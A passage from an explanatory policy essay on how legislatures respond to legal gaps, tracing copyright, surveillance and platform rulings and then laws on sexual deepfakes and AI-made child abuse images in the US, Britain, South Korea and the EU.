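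But a broad law can also pass quickly. The Philippine law was a general statute on electronic commerce, and it passed in weeks because the text was ready. Massachusetts had earlier bills to draw on, and Washington and Georgia could borrow from other states. Britain had no such text when the House of Lords ruled, and getting a finished proposal from the Law Commission took 18 of the 26 months. A ready text is not enough, though, since Leahy's 1995 bill was ready too.

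A clear victim seems to matter least, since the bill with the most sympathetic victim failed. But software companies are less sympathetic than a woman buying groceries, which may be part of why Congress did not close the gap exposed by *LaMacchia* sooner.

### The cyberbullying bill that failed

Megan Meier, a 13-year-old from Missouri, killed herself in October 2006 after receiving cruel messages from a boy she had met on the social network MySpace. The boy was fictitious, and an adult neighbor had helped create his profile. Missouri prosecutors found no state law that covered the neighbor's conduct, so federal prosecutors in Los Angeles, where MySpace had its servers, charged her under the federal hacking statute for breaking the site's terms of service. A jury convicted her of misdemeanors, but the judge threw out the verdict in 2009.

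In May 2008, Representative Linda Sánchez had introduced a bill named after Megan, and she tried again in the next Congress. It would have made it a federal crime, with up to two years in prison, to send electronic messages meant to "coerce, intimidate, harass, or cause substantial emotional distress" in support of severe, repeated and hostile behavior. The Digital Media Law Project's *The (Proposed) Megan Meier Cyberbullying Prevention Act Is Crazy* quoted and attacked that text. Read literally, it could cover a blogger who repeatedly insults a politician to upset him.

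A House subcommittee held a hearing on September 30, 2009, a few months after the judge set the verdict aside. The American Civil Liberties Union submitted a statement raising free-speech objections (ACLU, 2009). eSchool News' *Lawmakers seek ways to stop cyber bullying* (2009) reported that members struggled with the same problem. Washington Internet Daily's *Judiciary Subcommittee Considers Conflicting Solutions to Cyberbullying* (2009) reported that the Democratic chairman and the senior Republican both appeared doubtful. A rival bill offered grants for teaching online safety instead. Sánchez's bill never reached a vote.

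Congress did not pass the bill, even though it was in session, a child had died, the case was a national scandal and the prosecution had failed. The bill lacked a definition that separated the conduct everyone condemned from speech that the First Amendment protects. Cruelty is harder to describe in a statute than the use of a camera under a skirt. Party conflict had little to do with the bill's failure, because the first version had a Republican co-sponsor and members of both parties had doubts. Missouri amended its own harassment law in 2008, so the gap closed in the state where the harm occurred but not in federal law.

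On this evidence, legislatures close gaps in criminal law fastest when they can define the conduct without covering much else, someone has already drafted the wording, and they are in session. Bills against AI-made sexual images of real people meet the first condition fairly well, though less easily than bills about hidden cameras.

### Why the famous cases are a poor guide

Six cases and one failure are too few to prove any of this, and they are not a fair sample. The Massachusetts law drew national coverage because it took only two days, while a state that left the same gap open for ten years gave reporters no event to cover. When the Georgia court ruled in 2016, fourteen years after *Glas*, many other states still had no law that clearly covered the conduct, as Vice reported at the time.

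The cases also begin with a prosecutor willing to try a doubtful charge. The prosecutor in Glas's case told The Seattle Times that losing was not a great surprise. Others never bring charges, and Colvin's figures suggest this can be common, since only six of the 270 incidents that officials had verified went to court. Occasionally a legislature acts without waiting for a court ruling. California amended its voyeurism law after Orange County prosecutors concluded in 1998 that they could not charge men who hid cameras in bags.

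Measuring how often legislatures respond would require a list of the prosecutions that failed or never started because no law applied, including those that led to no new law. Christiansen and Eskridge could start from a complete set of Supreme Court decisions, but no comparable list seems to exist for state trial courts and prosecutors' offices.

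## Copyright, surveillance and platform rulings that took longer to answer

Copyright and communications cases differ from the photography cases in who stands to lose from a fix. When a court decides that an old statute does not cover a new way of using songs, films or private information, an industry or agency with lobbyists in Washington is usually already benefiting from the gap. Congress then tends to wait until the competing groups agree.

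| Ruling | Decided | Statute that followed | Signed | Response delay | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *White-Smith* (piano rolls) | February 24, 1908 | Copyright Act of 1909 | March 4, 1909 | 1 year | July 1, 1909 |
| *Fortnightly* (cable television) | June 17, 1968 | Copyright Act of 1976 | October 19, 1976 | 8 years 4 months | January 1, 1978 |
| *Teleprompter* (cable television) | March 4, 1974 | Copyright Act of 1976 | October 19, 1976 | 2 years 7 months | January 1, 1978 |
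| *Smith* (dialed numbers) | June 20, 1979 | Electronic Communications Privacy Act | October 21, 1986 | 7 years 4 months | January 1987 |
| *Sony* (video recorders) | January 17, 1984 | Digital Millennium Copyright Act | October 28, 1998 | 14 years 9 months | At once for most of it |
| *Stratton Oakmont* (online forums) | May 24, 1995 | Section 230 | February 8, 1996 | 260 days | At once |
| *Van Buren* (computer misuse) | June 3, 2021 | None by January 2025 | | | |

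### Piano rolls and the two-cent license

A player piano plays a tune from a roll of punched paper. American companies made at least a million rolls in 1902, and the law did not clearly require them to pay the composers. A music publisher sued the Apollo Company over its rolls of two songs. In *White-Smith Music Publishing Company v. Apollo Company* (1908), the Supreme Court ruled that a roll was not a copy of the sheet music, because a copy had to be "a written or printed record" of the music "in intelligible notation" and even the people who made the rolls could not read them as music. Lower courts had ruled much the same way since 1888, and the justices thought Congress might well have accepted that view by leaving it alone. Justice Holmes agreed with the result but thought anything that mechanically reproduced the tune ought to count as a copy, by a new statute if necessary.

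Congress passed a law about a year later, but only because it had been working on a general revision of copyright since 1905. *Copyright Legislation and Technological Change* (Litman, 1989) describes how that revision began. The Librarian of Congress invited authors, publishers, printers' unions and others who already benefited from copyright to a series of conferences, but not the makers of piano rolls, phonographs or films. The conferences produced a bill that gave composers full control over mechanical reproduction, and the excluded companies denounced it at the hearings as a conspiracy. By 1908 Congress had four rival bills. A songwriters' representative then proposed that the two sides negotiate, and the chairman of the House committee promised that a bill they agreed on would pass.

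Much of the suspicion fell on Aeolian, a large player-piano company. According to Mostly IP History's *Player Pianos and the Origins of Compulsory Licensing* (2018), Aeolian had signed contracts in 1902 with many of the major publishers for whatever rights to piano rolls a court might recognize, and it paid for the lawsuit against Apollo. If composers had gained exclusive control of the rolls, Aeolian might have dominated the market.

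The 1909 Act avoided this with a compulsory license. Once a composer had allowed one company to make a roll or record of a song, any other company could make its own for two cents a copy. Composers were paid for these later versions but could not refuse them. The same rule covered phonograph records, although the talking-machine trade "knew nothing and cared less" about the copyright suit when it began, according to The Talking Machine World's *Decision in Famous Copyright Suit* (1908). The Act made no provision for broadcasting, and commercial radio arrived eleven years later.

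The film industry had not attended the hearings. In 1911 the Supreme Court held that showing an unlicensed film of the novel *Ben Hur* infringed the book's copyright. Film companies drafted an amendment, had it introduced in January 1912, and by March had settled with the theater owners who objected. Novelists were not part of the talks. Congress passed the agreed amendment that year, sharply cutting the damages a film company owed for using a novel.

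### Cable television and the 1976 Act

Most households in the hills of West Virginia could pick up only the local television stations. A company put antennas on the hilltops and ran cables to customers' homes, without paying for the films it carried. United Artists sued. The 1909 Copyright Act gave copyright owners control over public performances, so the case depended on whether the cable company "performed" the films. In *Fortnightly Corp. v. United Artists Television, Inc.* (1968), the Supreme Court reasoned that broadcasters perform and viewers do not, and that a cable system only helps viewers receive a signal.

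Justice Fortas, the lone dissenter, compared applying the old Act to cable with "trying to repair a television set with a mallet". He also thought it "hazardous to assume that Congress will act promptly". The House had passed a copyright revision the year before. The committee's version had included a detailed clause on cable, but members removed it on the floor because a different committee had jurisdiction over communications. The gap stayed open partly because two committees had a claim to the subject.

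By the time a second case reached the Supreme Court, cable companies were selling advertising, making programs and importing stations from far away. One system in New Mexico carried a Los Angeles station although 113 other stations were as near or nearer. In *Teleprompter Corp. v. Columbia Broadcasting System, Inc.* (1974), the justices held that carrying a signal was still not a performance, however far away the station was. The Court attributed the lack of legislation to the "diversity and delicacy of the interests" involved.

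The Federal Communications Commission had meanwhile protected broadcasters by restricting which distant stations a cable system could import. The restrictions relieved some of the pressure on Congress. They also gave cable and film companies something to bargain over, since cable companies wanted more stations and film companies wanted to be paid for the programs those stations carried.

According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *The Cable and Satellite Carrier Compulsory Licenses* (1992), an agreement between the cable and film industries finally let the whole copyright revision pass. Both chambers approved the final text on September 30, 1976, according to the legislative history printed with the House Judiciary Committee's *House Report No. 94-1476* (1976). Cable systems could carry any broadcast station without asking, but had to pay a royalty for distant ones. Larger systems paid an amount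 based on their receipts and on which signals the Commission's rules had allowed them to carry on April 15, 1976.

The Commission abolished those restrictions in 1980, but cable companies were still working out their payments under them in 1992. Satellites also changed the business soon after the Act passed, by allowing cable systems across the country to import the same few stations.

The other half of the 1976 fix was more durable. Congress redefined "perform" to include showing a work's images in any sequence, without mentioning any particular equipment. Almost forty years later, Aereo rented tiny antennas to subscribers and streamed broadcast television to them over the internet. In *ABC v. Aereo* (2014), the Supreme Court noted that a primary purpose of the 1976 law had been to overturn its cable rulings. The majority found Aereo very similar to the old cable companies, as the law firm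 Davis Wright Tremaine (2014) explained. It held that Aereo needed permission, so Congress did not have to pass a new law.

### Home video recording

Litman argues that the law on home taping took so long to settle because nobody at the drafting conferences of the 1960s represented people who copied things at home. The delegates argued about commercial and institutional uses, and the 1976 Act left unclear whether a viewer could record a television program.

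Universal and Disney sued Sony over its Betamax recorder in 1976. In *Sony Corp. of America v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that recording a broadcast to watch later was usually fair use, which needs no permission. Sony could sell the machines because they had substantial lawful uses. The majority said Congress might want to take a fresh look at the technology.

Studios asked Congress for a royalty on recorders and blank tapes, and the electronics industry fought it. Neither side needed a deal badly enough, because Sony and its competitors had already won and the studios soon found they could earn a lot by selling and renting films on cassette. In the second session of the 1985–86 Congress, the only copyright bill to become law was a small fix to the cable license, according to *Copyright Law and Practice*.

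Christiansen and Eskridge count the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 as an override of *Sony*, but only in the weakest of their three senses. The Betamax case would come out the same way today. The Act forbids companies to sell devices designed to break copy protection, and it required new analog video recorders to respect one common protection system. By then more than four in five American homes had a video recorder, up from about one in ten at the time of the ruling, and the main dispute had moved to the internet.

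The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gave copyright owners a ban on circumvention devices. It also protected internet companies from damages for their users' infringements, provided that they removed material when an owner complained. Litman's *Digital Copyright* treats the law as a victory for copyright lobbyists that greatly expanded control over private uses. On that view, the law Congress passed fourteen years after *Sony* was more a new policy that incidentally affected the ruling than a late correction of it.

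### Records of dialed numbers

In 1976 the Baltimore police suspected Michael Smith of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. At their request, and without a warrant, the telephone company recorded the numbers he dialed. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this was not a search under the Fourth Amendment, because people know that the telephone company receives the numbers they dial.

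The ruling left Congress free to protect these records by statute, but Congress took more than seven years to do so. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 requires the police to get a court order before they record dialed numbers, but the judge must grant it once a government lawyer certifies that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. Police therefore kept most of the access the ruling had allowed.

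Few people had asked Congress for this change, because people seldom find out that the police have recorded the numbers they dial. It passed as a small part of a law on email, mobile phones and computer data, which technology companies wanted because customers worried about the privacy of their messages. Congress responded faster to a similar problem for newspapers. In May 1978 the Supreme Court let police search a student newspaper's offices for photographs. Publishers knew what they had lost and had the means to complain, and by October 1980 Congress had restricted such searches.

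### Prodigy and section 230

In October 1994 an anonymous user posted on a discussion board run by Prodigy, an online service with about two million subscribers, and accused the brokerage firm Stratton Oakmont of fraud. The firm sued Prodigy for libel. A New York trial judge ruled in May 1995 that Prodigy was legally responsible for the post as its publisher, because it screened messages and advertised itself as a family service. An earlier ruling had protected CompuServe, a competitor that did not review what people posted. Under these rulings, a company could become liable for its users' posts by trying to remove offensive ones.

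The ruling did not expose a legal gap in the usual sense, since the judge had found that existing law gave the plaintiff a remedy. It hurt online companies, whose argument appealed to both parties in a Congress then worried about pornography on the internet. Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote an amendment under which a service is not treated as the publisher of what its users post and does not lose that protection by moderating. The House adopted it in August 1995 by 420 votes to 4.

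The amendment became section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which was part of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, a rewrite of telephone, cable and broadcasting law that Congress had been negotiating for years. Congress rarely overrides telecommunications rulings, and a separate bill answering one state trial judge probably would not have moved so fast. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the Communications Decency Act's main restrictions on indecent material, but section 230 was not part of that challenge and survived.

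### A hacking ruling that Congress left alone

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a license plate in exchange for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. He had permission to use the database, but not for that purpose. Federal prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which they had also used in the Megan Meier case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Act's ban on exceeding authorized access covers people who enter off-limits parts of a computer, but not people who misuse information they may lawfully see. The majority worried that the government's reading would criminalize employees who read the news on a work computer.

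Neither that Congress nor the next one, which ended in January 2025, overrode the decision. The ruling looked like a good candidate for an override, since the federal government had lost and a corrupt police search is hard to defend. But the broader reading of the statute had many critics, including security researchers, civil liberties groups and some technology companies, and members of Congress had introduced a bill in 2013 to narrow the statute in much the same way. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, so it was not pressing for wider powers. Other laws on bribery, trade secrets and privacy also cover some of the conduct that the ruling put outside the Act. The three and a half years from the ruling to the end of the second Congress is also less than the median delay for overrides.

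### Bargains, large bills and the advantage of the winner

Copyright bills stall when the affected industries stop negotiating. In the spring of 1988, a House subcommittee repeatedly scheduled a vote on a satellite television bill and canceled it each time because the networks and the satellite companies had not settled. They reached a deal in July, and the bill became law that autumn. Litman describes an arrangement in which Congress agreed not to judge the substance of a copyright bill if the industries wrote one they could all support. This saves legislators work on a technical subject, but it gives any industry in the negotiations something close to a veto.

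A ruling also changes what each side will accept, because it decides what happens if the talks fail. The composers' bill of 1906 would have given them complete control over piano rolls, but after they lost in court, they settled for two cents a roll. Cable companies had won twice in court by 1976, and that year's Copyright Act let them keep carrying programs without permission as long as they paid. In both cases the winner gave up free use and kept access. The side that benefits from the gap also has less reason to hurry, because it keeps collecting its gains during the bargaining. Similar positions are forming in the copyright suits over AI training.

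Putting a fix into a larger bill can help, because an industry that loses on one clause can gain on another, but the fix then becomes law only when the whole bill does. *White-Smith* came three years into a revision that was nearly finished, and *Stratton Oakmont* came a few months before a telecommunications bill reached the House floor. *Fortnightly* came thirteen years into a revision that took eight more. Cable television itself didn't require that long a wait, and a separate bill might have been quicker, but it would have left the film companies with less to offer in exchange.

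In 1980 Congress skipped the bargaining and added explicit rules on computer software to the copyright statute, using wording from an expert commission it had set up to study new technology. Litman calls this the single notable exception in the history of copyright revision. Britain's Law Commission similarly drafted the country's hacking law. The software industry was still young, which may be why the expert proposal did not meet the resistance that others had.

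### Why a quick fix can be hard to change

The 1909 Act exempted music played on coin-operated machines, to protect penny arcades, whose music was supposed to help sell sheet music. Jukebox owners later built an industry on this exemption. Composers got bills introduced in 1945, 1947 and 1951 to repeal or restrict it, but jukebox owners defeated them. The exemption lasted until the 1976 Act replaced it with a license fee. The two-cent rate for records also held until 1978, though consumer prices had risen more than sixfold. When the House passed another overhaul of music licensing in 2018, Representative Bob Goodlatte argued that the law should no longer be based on piano rolls.

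Litman blames part of this on narrow drafting. Industries negotiate clauses to fit the machines they know, and the clauses stop fitting when the machines change. People who were not at the talks then find that the law is against them. After 1976, veterans' groups discovered that they owed royalties for the music at their charity events, and they persuaded Congress to exempt them. Litman recommends flexible, general provisions. The later history of the 1976 Act supports her, since its general definition of performance covered Aereo, while its royalty formula was out of date within four years.

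Section 230 shows the opposite risk. The law is short and general and has not become obsolete, but a rule that Congress wrote for message boards came to cover search engines, social networks and marketplaces. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that it protected a service even after someone had warned the service about a defamatory post, and other courts followed. People harmed by what users posted often had no claim against the companies that ran these services. The companies had grown up under the rule and had good reason to defend it. Congress made its first substantial exception, for sex trafficking, in 2018, 22 years after the law passed.

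Even near-unanimous support may not be enough to update an old law. The 1986 privacy law let investigators obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant, because services then rarely kept messages that long and older ones seemed abandoned. In 2010 a federal appeals court found this unconstitutional, and large email companies began to insist on warrants. In 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to require warrants by statute. Civil agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which cannot obtain criminal warrants, objected to losing their access, and the bill died in the Senate.

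## Sexual deepfakes and AI-made abuse images in many legislatures

A sexual deepfake is a sexual image or video of a real person, made or altered with AI without that person's consent. Since 2017, Congress, every American state legislature, the European Union and many national parliaments have faced this harm. That makes it a fairer test than the older criminal cases, because the record includes slow legislatures as well as fast ones.

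### State laws from 2019 to 2026

In late 2017 a Reddit user began posting pornographic videos with actresses' faces swapped in, and others copied the method. Most US states already had a "revenge porn" law against sharing real intimate pictures of someone without their consent. A deepfake could fall outside such a law because the naked body in the picture is not the victim's.

Virginia closed this gap in 2019 by adding deepfakes to its existing law, according to MultiState's tracker *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes*. California gave victims a right to sue the same year but set no criminal penalty. Hawaii and Georgia acted in 2021, and Illinois, Texas, New York, Minnesota and Louisiana followed in 2023.

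Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks US elections and legislation, keeps the best running count for later years. The count appears in Yanora (2024), *Ballotpedia launches Artificial Intelligence Deepfake Legislation Tracker*; Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025); its standing page, *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*; and Ryan (2026), *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*.

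| Date | States with a law on sexual deepfakes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | At least 2 | MultiState |
| End of 2021 | At least 4 | MultiState |
| End of 2023 | At least 9 | MultiState |
| June 21, 2024 | 29 | Yanora |
| January 2025 | 32 | Ballotpedia |
| July 10, 2025 | 45 | Ballotpedia |
| January 9, 2026 | 46 | Ballotpedia |
| July 2026 | 48 | Ryan |

Half the states had a law by 2024, about six and a half years after the first deepfakes. That is slower than the median congressional override and much slower than the states' responses to covert photography. But few people could make a convincing deepfake in 2017. Free image generators such as Stable Diffusion spread in 2022, and half the states had a law less than two years later.

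Part of the jump from 9 to 29 comes from a difference in counting. MultiState names only some of the early laws, while Ballotpedia also counts laws that cover only AI-made images of child abuse. The rest is a real increase. In October 2023, boys at high schools in New Jersey and Texas made fake nudes of their classmates, and in January 2024 fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X. Legislatures were convening as these stories reached the news, and lawmakers in 22 states passed 29 laws in 2024.

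The legislative calendar affected the count again in 2025. Thirteen more states passed their first law between January and early July, when most legislatures are in session, and the total rose by only one in the following six months. The legislatures of Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas meet only in odd-numbered years, as Yanora notes, so they had no regular session in 2024.

State laws on sexual deepfakes differ in whom they protect and what they forbid. According to Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a bill-by-bill table from a consumer advocacy group, 44 states had a law protecting people of any age as of October 20, 2025. Mississippi and West Virginia protected only minors, and Alaska, Missouri, New Mexico and Ohio had passed no law. Many of the laws punish only sharing, but in August 2025 Michigan made it illegal even to create such an image without the person's written consent, according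 to 404 Media's *Almost Every State Has Its Own Deepfakes Law Now*. *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States* (Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo, 2025) analyzed 319 state bills from 2019 to 2024 and called the overall approach fragmented.

Bills often failed even where nobody defended the conduct. Public Citizen lists eleven failed bills in Connecticut, which finally passed its law through an amendment to the state budget. Missouri had six failed bills and no law. A popular proposal could fail in several sessions before someone attached it to another bill.

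### The Take It Down Act

Congress took longer to act than the first states did. In 2022 it passed a law letting victims of revenge porn sue in federal court, but the law does not mention altered images, and whether it covers them is unsettled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025).

The Texas school case of October 2023 prompted a federal criminal law. Elliston Berry, who was 14, and her mother spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the pictures, then went to Senator Ted Cruz. Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2024. The Senate passed it that December, and negotiators added it to a year-end spending package that collapsed for unrelated reasons. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025. The Senate passed it unanimously on February 13, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals,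 and the House passed it on April 28 by 409 to 2. Both opponents were Republicans, Deseret News (2025) reported. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025, about nineteen months after the Texas case.

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a "digital forgery". If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher meant to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime.

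Those provisions took effect immediately. Websites and apps that host users' content had another year, until May 19, 2026, to set up a way for victims to request removal. They must now take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these platform requirements.

The Act does not criminalize making a deepfake that the maker keeps private, and it does not let victims sue. In July 2024 the Senate passed a separate bill that would let victims of deepfakes sue, but the House did not pass it. The Senate passed the bill again in January 2026.

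The Congressional Research Service also identified two places where the Act's drafting could open a new gap. Congress did not define "publish", so a court might decide that sending an image to one person by direct message does not count. The criminal part of the Act also distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only the former. A court could therefore conclude that platforms need not remove deepfakes, even though Congress passed the Act largely because of them. That reading will probably fail, because the Act's definitions describe a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

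The Act leaves state laws in force, as WashU Law's *Explicit Images* notes. A few weeks after it passed, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI models, which might have put some of the state laws in doubt. Senators discussed an exception for laws on child abuse material and on people's likenesses, then voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole ban.

### Why both parties voted for these laws

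Ballotpedia counted 174 state deepfake laws of all kinds between 2019 and July 2025. States under full Republican control passed 80, states under full Democratic control passed 69, and states with divided government passed 25. Eighty-three of the laws had sponsors from both parties.

The 2025 figures allow a closer look, and about two-thirds of the laws passed that year concerned sexual images. Legislators had 335 deepfake bills before them. By July 10, 28 percent of those with sponsors from both parties had become law, compared with 16 percent of the Republican bills and 11 percent of the Democratic ones. States with divided government had 20 percent of the bills and passed 19 percent of the laws, so divided control does not seem to have slowed them. (Democratic states look slow in this count partly because several of their legislatures were still in session in July.)

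CAID's *Deepfakes and the Law*, a 50-state analysis, attributes the success of these bills to a template that legislators know well, in which a bill names a victim, defines the act, attaches a penalty and refers to the existing criminal code. The use of AI to make the image hardly affects the drafting. The photography bills also fit this template, unlike the cyberbullying bill named after Megan Meier.

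The spatial model also predicts agreement here, because having no law on deepfakes was far from what either party wanted. The companies that might have blocked such bills had little to lose. Meta, Google, Snap and TikTok endorsed the Take It Down Act, which copies a notice-and-removal system they already ran for copyright. Some civil liberties groups objected that people would use false notices to remove lawful posts, but their objections changed few votes.

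Legislatures agree less on laws that reach beyond the person who shares the image. States were slower to regulate political deepfakes, which come closer to protected speech, and 33 had such laws by July 2026. Laws aimed at the companies that make the tools have met even more resistance.

### South Korea, Britain and the European Union

South Korea had a deepfake law before most American states. In 2020 its National Assembly made creating or distributing sexual deepfakes punishable by up to five years in prison. Making one was a crime only if the maker intended to distribute it, and watching or saving one was legal. In August 2024 journalists and victims exposed networks of channels on the messaging app Telegram where users traded fake sexual images of students, teachers and soldiers, often sorted by school. The Assembly passed an amendment on September 26, effective mid-October. Possessing,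 buying, saving or watching a sexual deepfake now carries up to three years in prison. The maximum for making one rose to seven years, and prosecutors no longer have to prove an intent to distribute. The new penalties apply to users and place no duty on Telegram.

Britain legislated in smaller steps. A 2015 offense covering England and Wales expressly excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. The Law Commission recommended closing this gap in July 2022, and Parliament closed it in the Online Safety Act of October 2023. Since January 31, 2024, it has been a crime to share, without consent, an intimate image that shows "or appears to show" another person.

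Making a sexual deepfake and keeping it remained legal. In April 2024 the British government promised to change that, but its bill fell when it called an election the next month. Parliament created the offense in June 2025, in a law about data, but left the government to decide when it would take effect. The government had not set a date when the Grok scandal broke, and the offense came into force in February 2026, nearly eight months after the law was enacted.

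Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into X. Around New Year 2026, users found that it would edit photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or less, and post the results publicly. Techdirt, a technology news site, reports that Musk joined in the joking before warning that people who made illegal images would "suffer consequences".

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, did not originally ban nudification apps. But in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed amending the Act, mainly to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, so lawmakers could add a ban to an existing bill. Michael McNamara, the Irish member of the European Parliament steering the amendment, led the push for the ban, according to Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*. The amendment entered into force on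 July 27, 2026. The ban has applied since December 2, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

The EU's AI Act prohibits selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or any system that makes child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Ordinary image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

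The EU's AI Act places no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a case such as a teenager using AI to make a fake nude image of a classmate is left to national criminal law. A separate 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to make publishing harmful sexual deepfakes a crime.

| Law | Trigger | From trigger to enactment | Until the rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|
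| US Take It Down Act | School deepfakes, October 2023 | 19 months | None for crimes; 12 months for platforms |
| South Korea, 2024 amendment | Telegram channels, August 2024 | Under 2 months | None |
| UK offense of making a deepfake | Government promise, April 2024 | 14 months | Nearly 8 months |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Grok, around New Year 2026 | About 7 months | About 4 months |

The table measures time from a scandal or a promise because no court ruling prompted any of these laws. This makes the legislatures look faster than they were, since people had been making sexual deepfakes for years by then. South Korea and the EU were also quick partly because South Korea could widen a 2020 offense and the EU already had an amendment pending.

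### From *Free Speech Coalition* to *Anderegg*

Realistic images of child abuse that show no real child are harder to ban in the United States because the Constitution limits what legislatures can prohibit.

The Supreme Court held in 1982 that the First Amendment does not protect child pornography, mainly because making it harms the children in it. In 1996, Congress extended the ban to any image that "appears to be" of a minor because it expected computer graphics to improve, an unusual case of a legislature acting before the technology arrived. The Court struck that provision down in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* on April 16, 2002. It reasoned that a virtual image records no crime and that making one creates no victim, and that the ban could reach serious films in which adult actors play teenagers. The government argued that such images might encourage abusers and would make it harder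 to prove that real pictures were real, but the Court did not think either argument justified banning otherwise lawful speech.

Congress responded in 379 days, when President George W. Bush signed the PROTECT Act on April 30, 2003, after votes of 98–0 in the Senate and 400–25 in the House. The Act narrowed the old definition to images "indistinguishable from" those of a real minor, but let defendants avoid conviction under it by proving that no real child was involved. It also made obscene images of child abuse a separate crime, whether or not the child exists. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, a narrow category of sexual material, so Congress expected this second provision to survive in court.

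The 2003 obscenity provision had been law for more than twenty years before someone tested it on AI images. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderegg* (2026), Meta reported in October 2023 that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-made abuse images to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin software engineer. The government alleges that he ran Stable Diffusion on his laptop, added components that let it draw genitals, and generated hundreds of realistic images of young children. It concedes that none of the charged images shows a real child. Prosecutors charged him under the provision with producing, distributing and possessing the images and with sending them to a minor.

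In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the possession charge and kept the other three. The government appealed, and on August 25, 2026, the appeals court upheld the dismissal.

The reasoning depends on two older rulings. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone merely for having obscene material at home. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it made an exception for child pornography, but that case concerned real children. To extend the exception to virtual images, the government had to rely on arguments that the Court had rejected in 2002. The appeals judges wrote that they had "some concerns" about where these cases draw the line, and that today's image tools were probably unimaginable when the Court drew it. But they said only the Supreme Court could move it.

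Two scholars at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, want the Supreme Court to address the issue. *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography* (Lyons, 2026) argues that the arrival of AI-made abuse images at scale at least warrants reconsidering the Court's 2002 reasoning, and *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age* (Calvert, 2026) asks the Court to clarify the law. Two changes since 2002 support them. Investigators now have to work out whether a realistic image shows a child who needs rescuing, which was mostly a hypothetical problem then. And in 2023 researchers at Stanford found more than a thousand verified abuse images in a dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion, which weakens the premise that no child was harmed in the making. Against this, *Stanley* protects what people keep in their own homes, however offensive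 it is, and the ruling does little to hinder prosecutors when the defendant also shares the images, as Anderegg allegedly did.

The remaining gap is private possession of obscene AI images that show no real child, and Congress cannot close it with an ordinary statute. The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, but *A court's ruling on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (Hayes, 2026) reported an advocate's concern that the decision could complicate investigations in Missouri.

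### State laws on AI-made child abuse images

The gap was simpler in some states because their child pornography laws required a real child, so local prosecutors could not charge AI images. The Ventura County district attorney in California could not prosecute eight cases for this reason between December 2023 and September 2024, and pressed the legislature to change the law. No court had ruled on the gap when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill, AB 1831, at the end of that month. It took effect on January 1, 2025.

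South Dakota added computer-generated images to its law on abuse images in early 2024. Alabama extended its definition that year to "virtually indistinguishable" depictions, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. Other states needed no amendment because they had already copied the federal wording on computer-generated images, some as early as the 1990s. Ballotpedia leaves those older statutes out of its count.

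The new state laws are subject to the same constitutional limit as the federal one. Courts will uphold a ban on possessing images that show a real child's face, but after *Anderegg* a defendant who kept wholly invented images at home has a strong argument against it. Britain has avoided the problem since 1994, when Parliament extended its law on indecent photographs of children to "pseudo-photographs", meaning images that look like photographs. In 2024 a British court sentenced a man to 18 years for offenses that included using AI to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images.

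### Enforcement, and whether the images became rarer

Prosecutors and regulators have begun to use the new laws. LeoDex's *TAKE IT DOWN Act becomes law* dates the first conviction under the federal Act to April 2026, eleven months after it was signed. The day after the platform duties began, the FTC announced warning letters to a dozen websites, Newsroom America reported. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could report a platform that had missed the 48-hour limit. Warnings and complaint forms are an early stage of enforcement, and platforms that ignore them have so far faced few consequences.

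In the Grok affair, police arrested several users for making child abuse images, in some cases after X reported them. Victims have sued xAI, and xAI has sued one of its users. The company restricted the feature in mid-January 2026, months before the EU finished its amendment, so existing law and public anger probably did more to stop it than any new statute.

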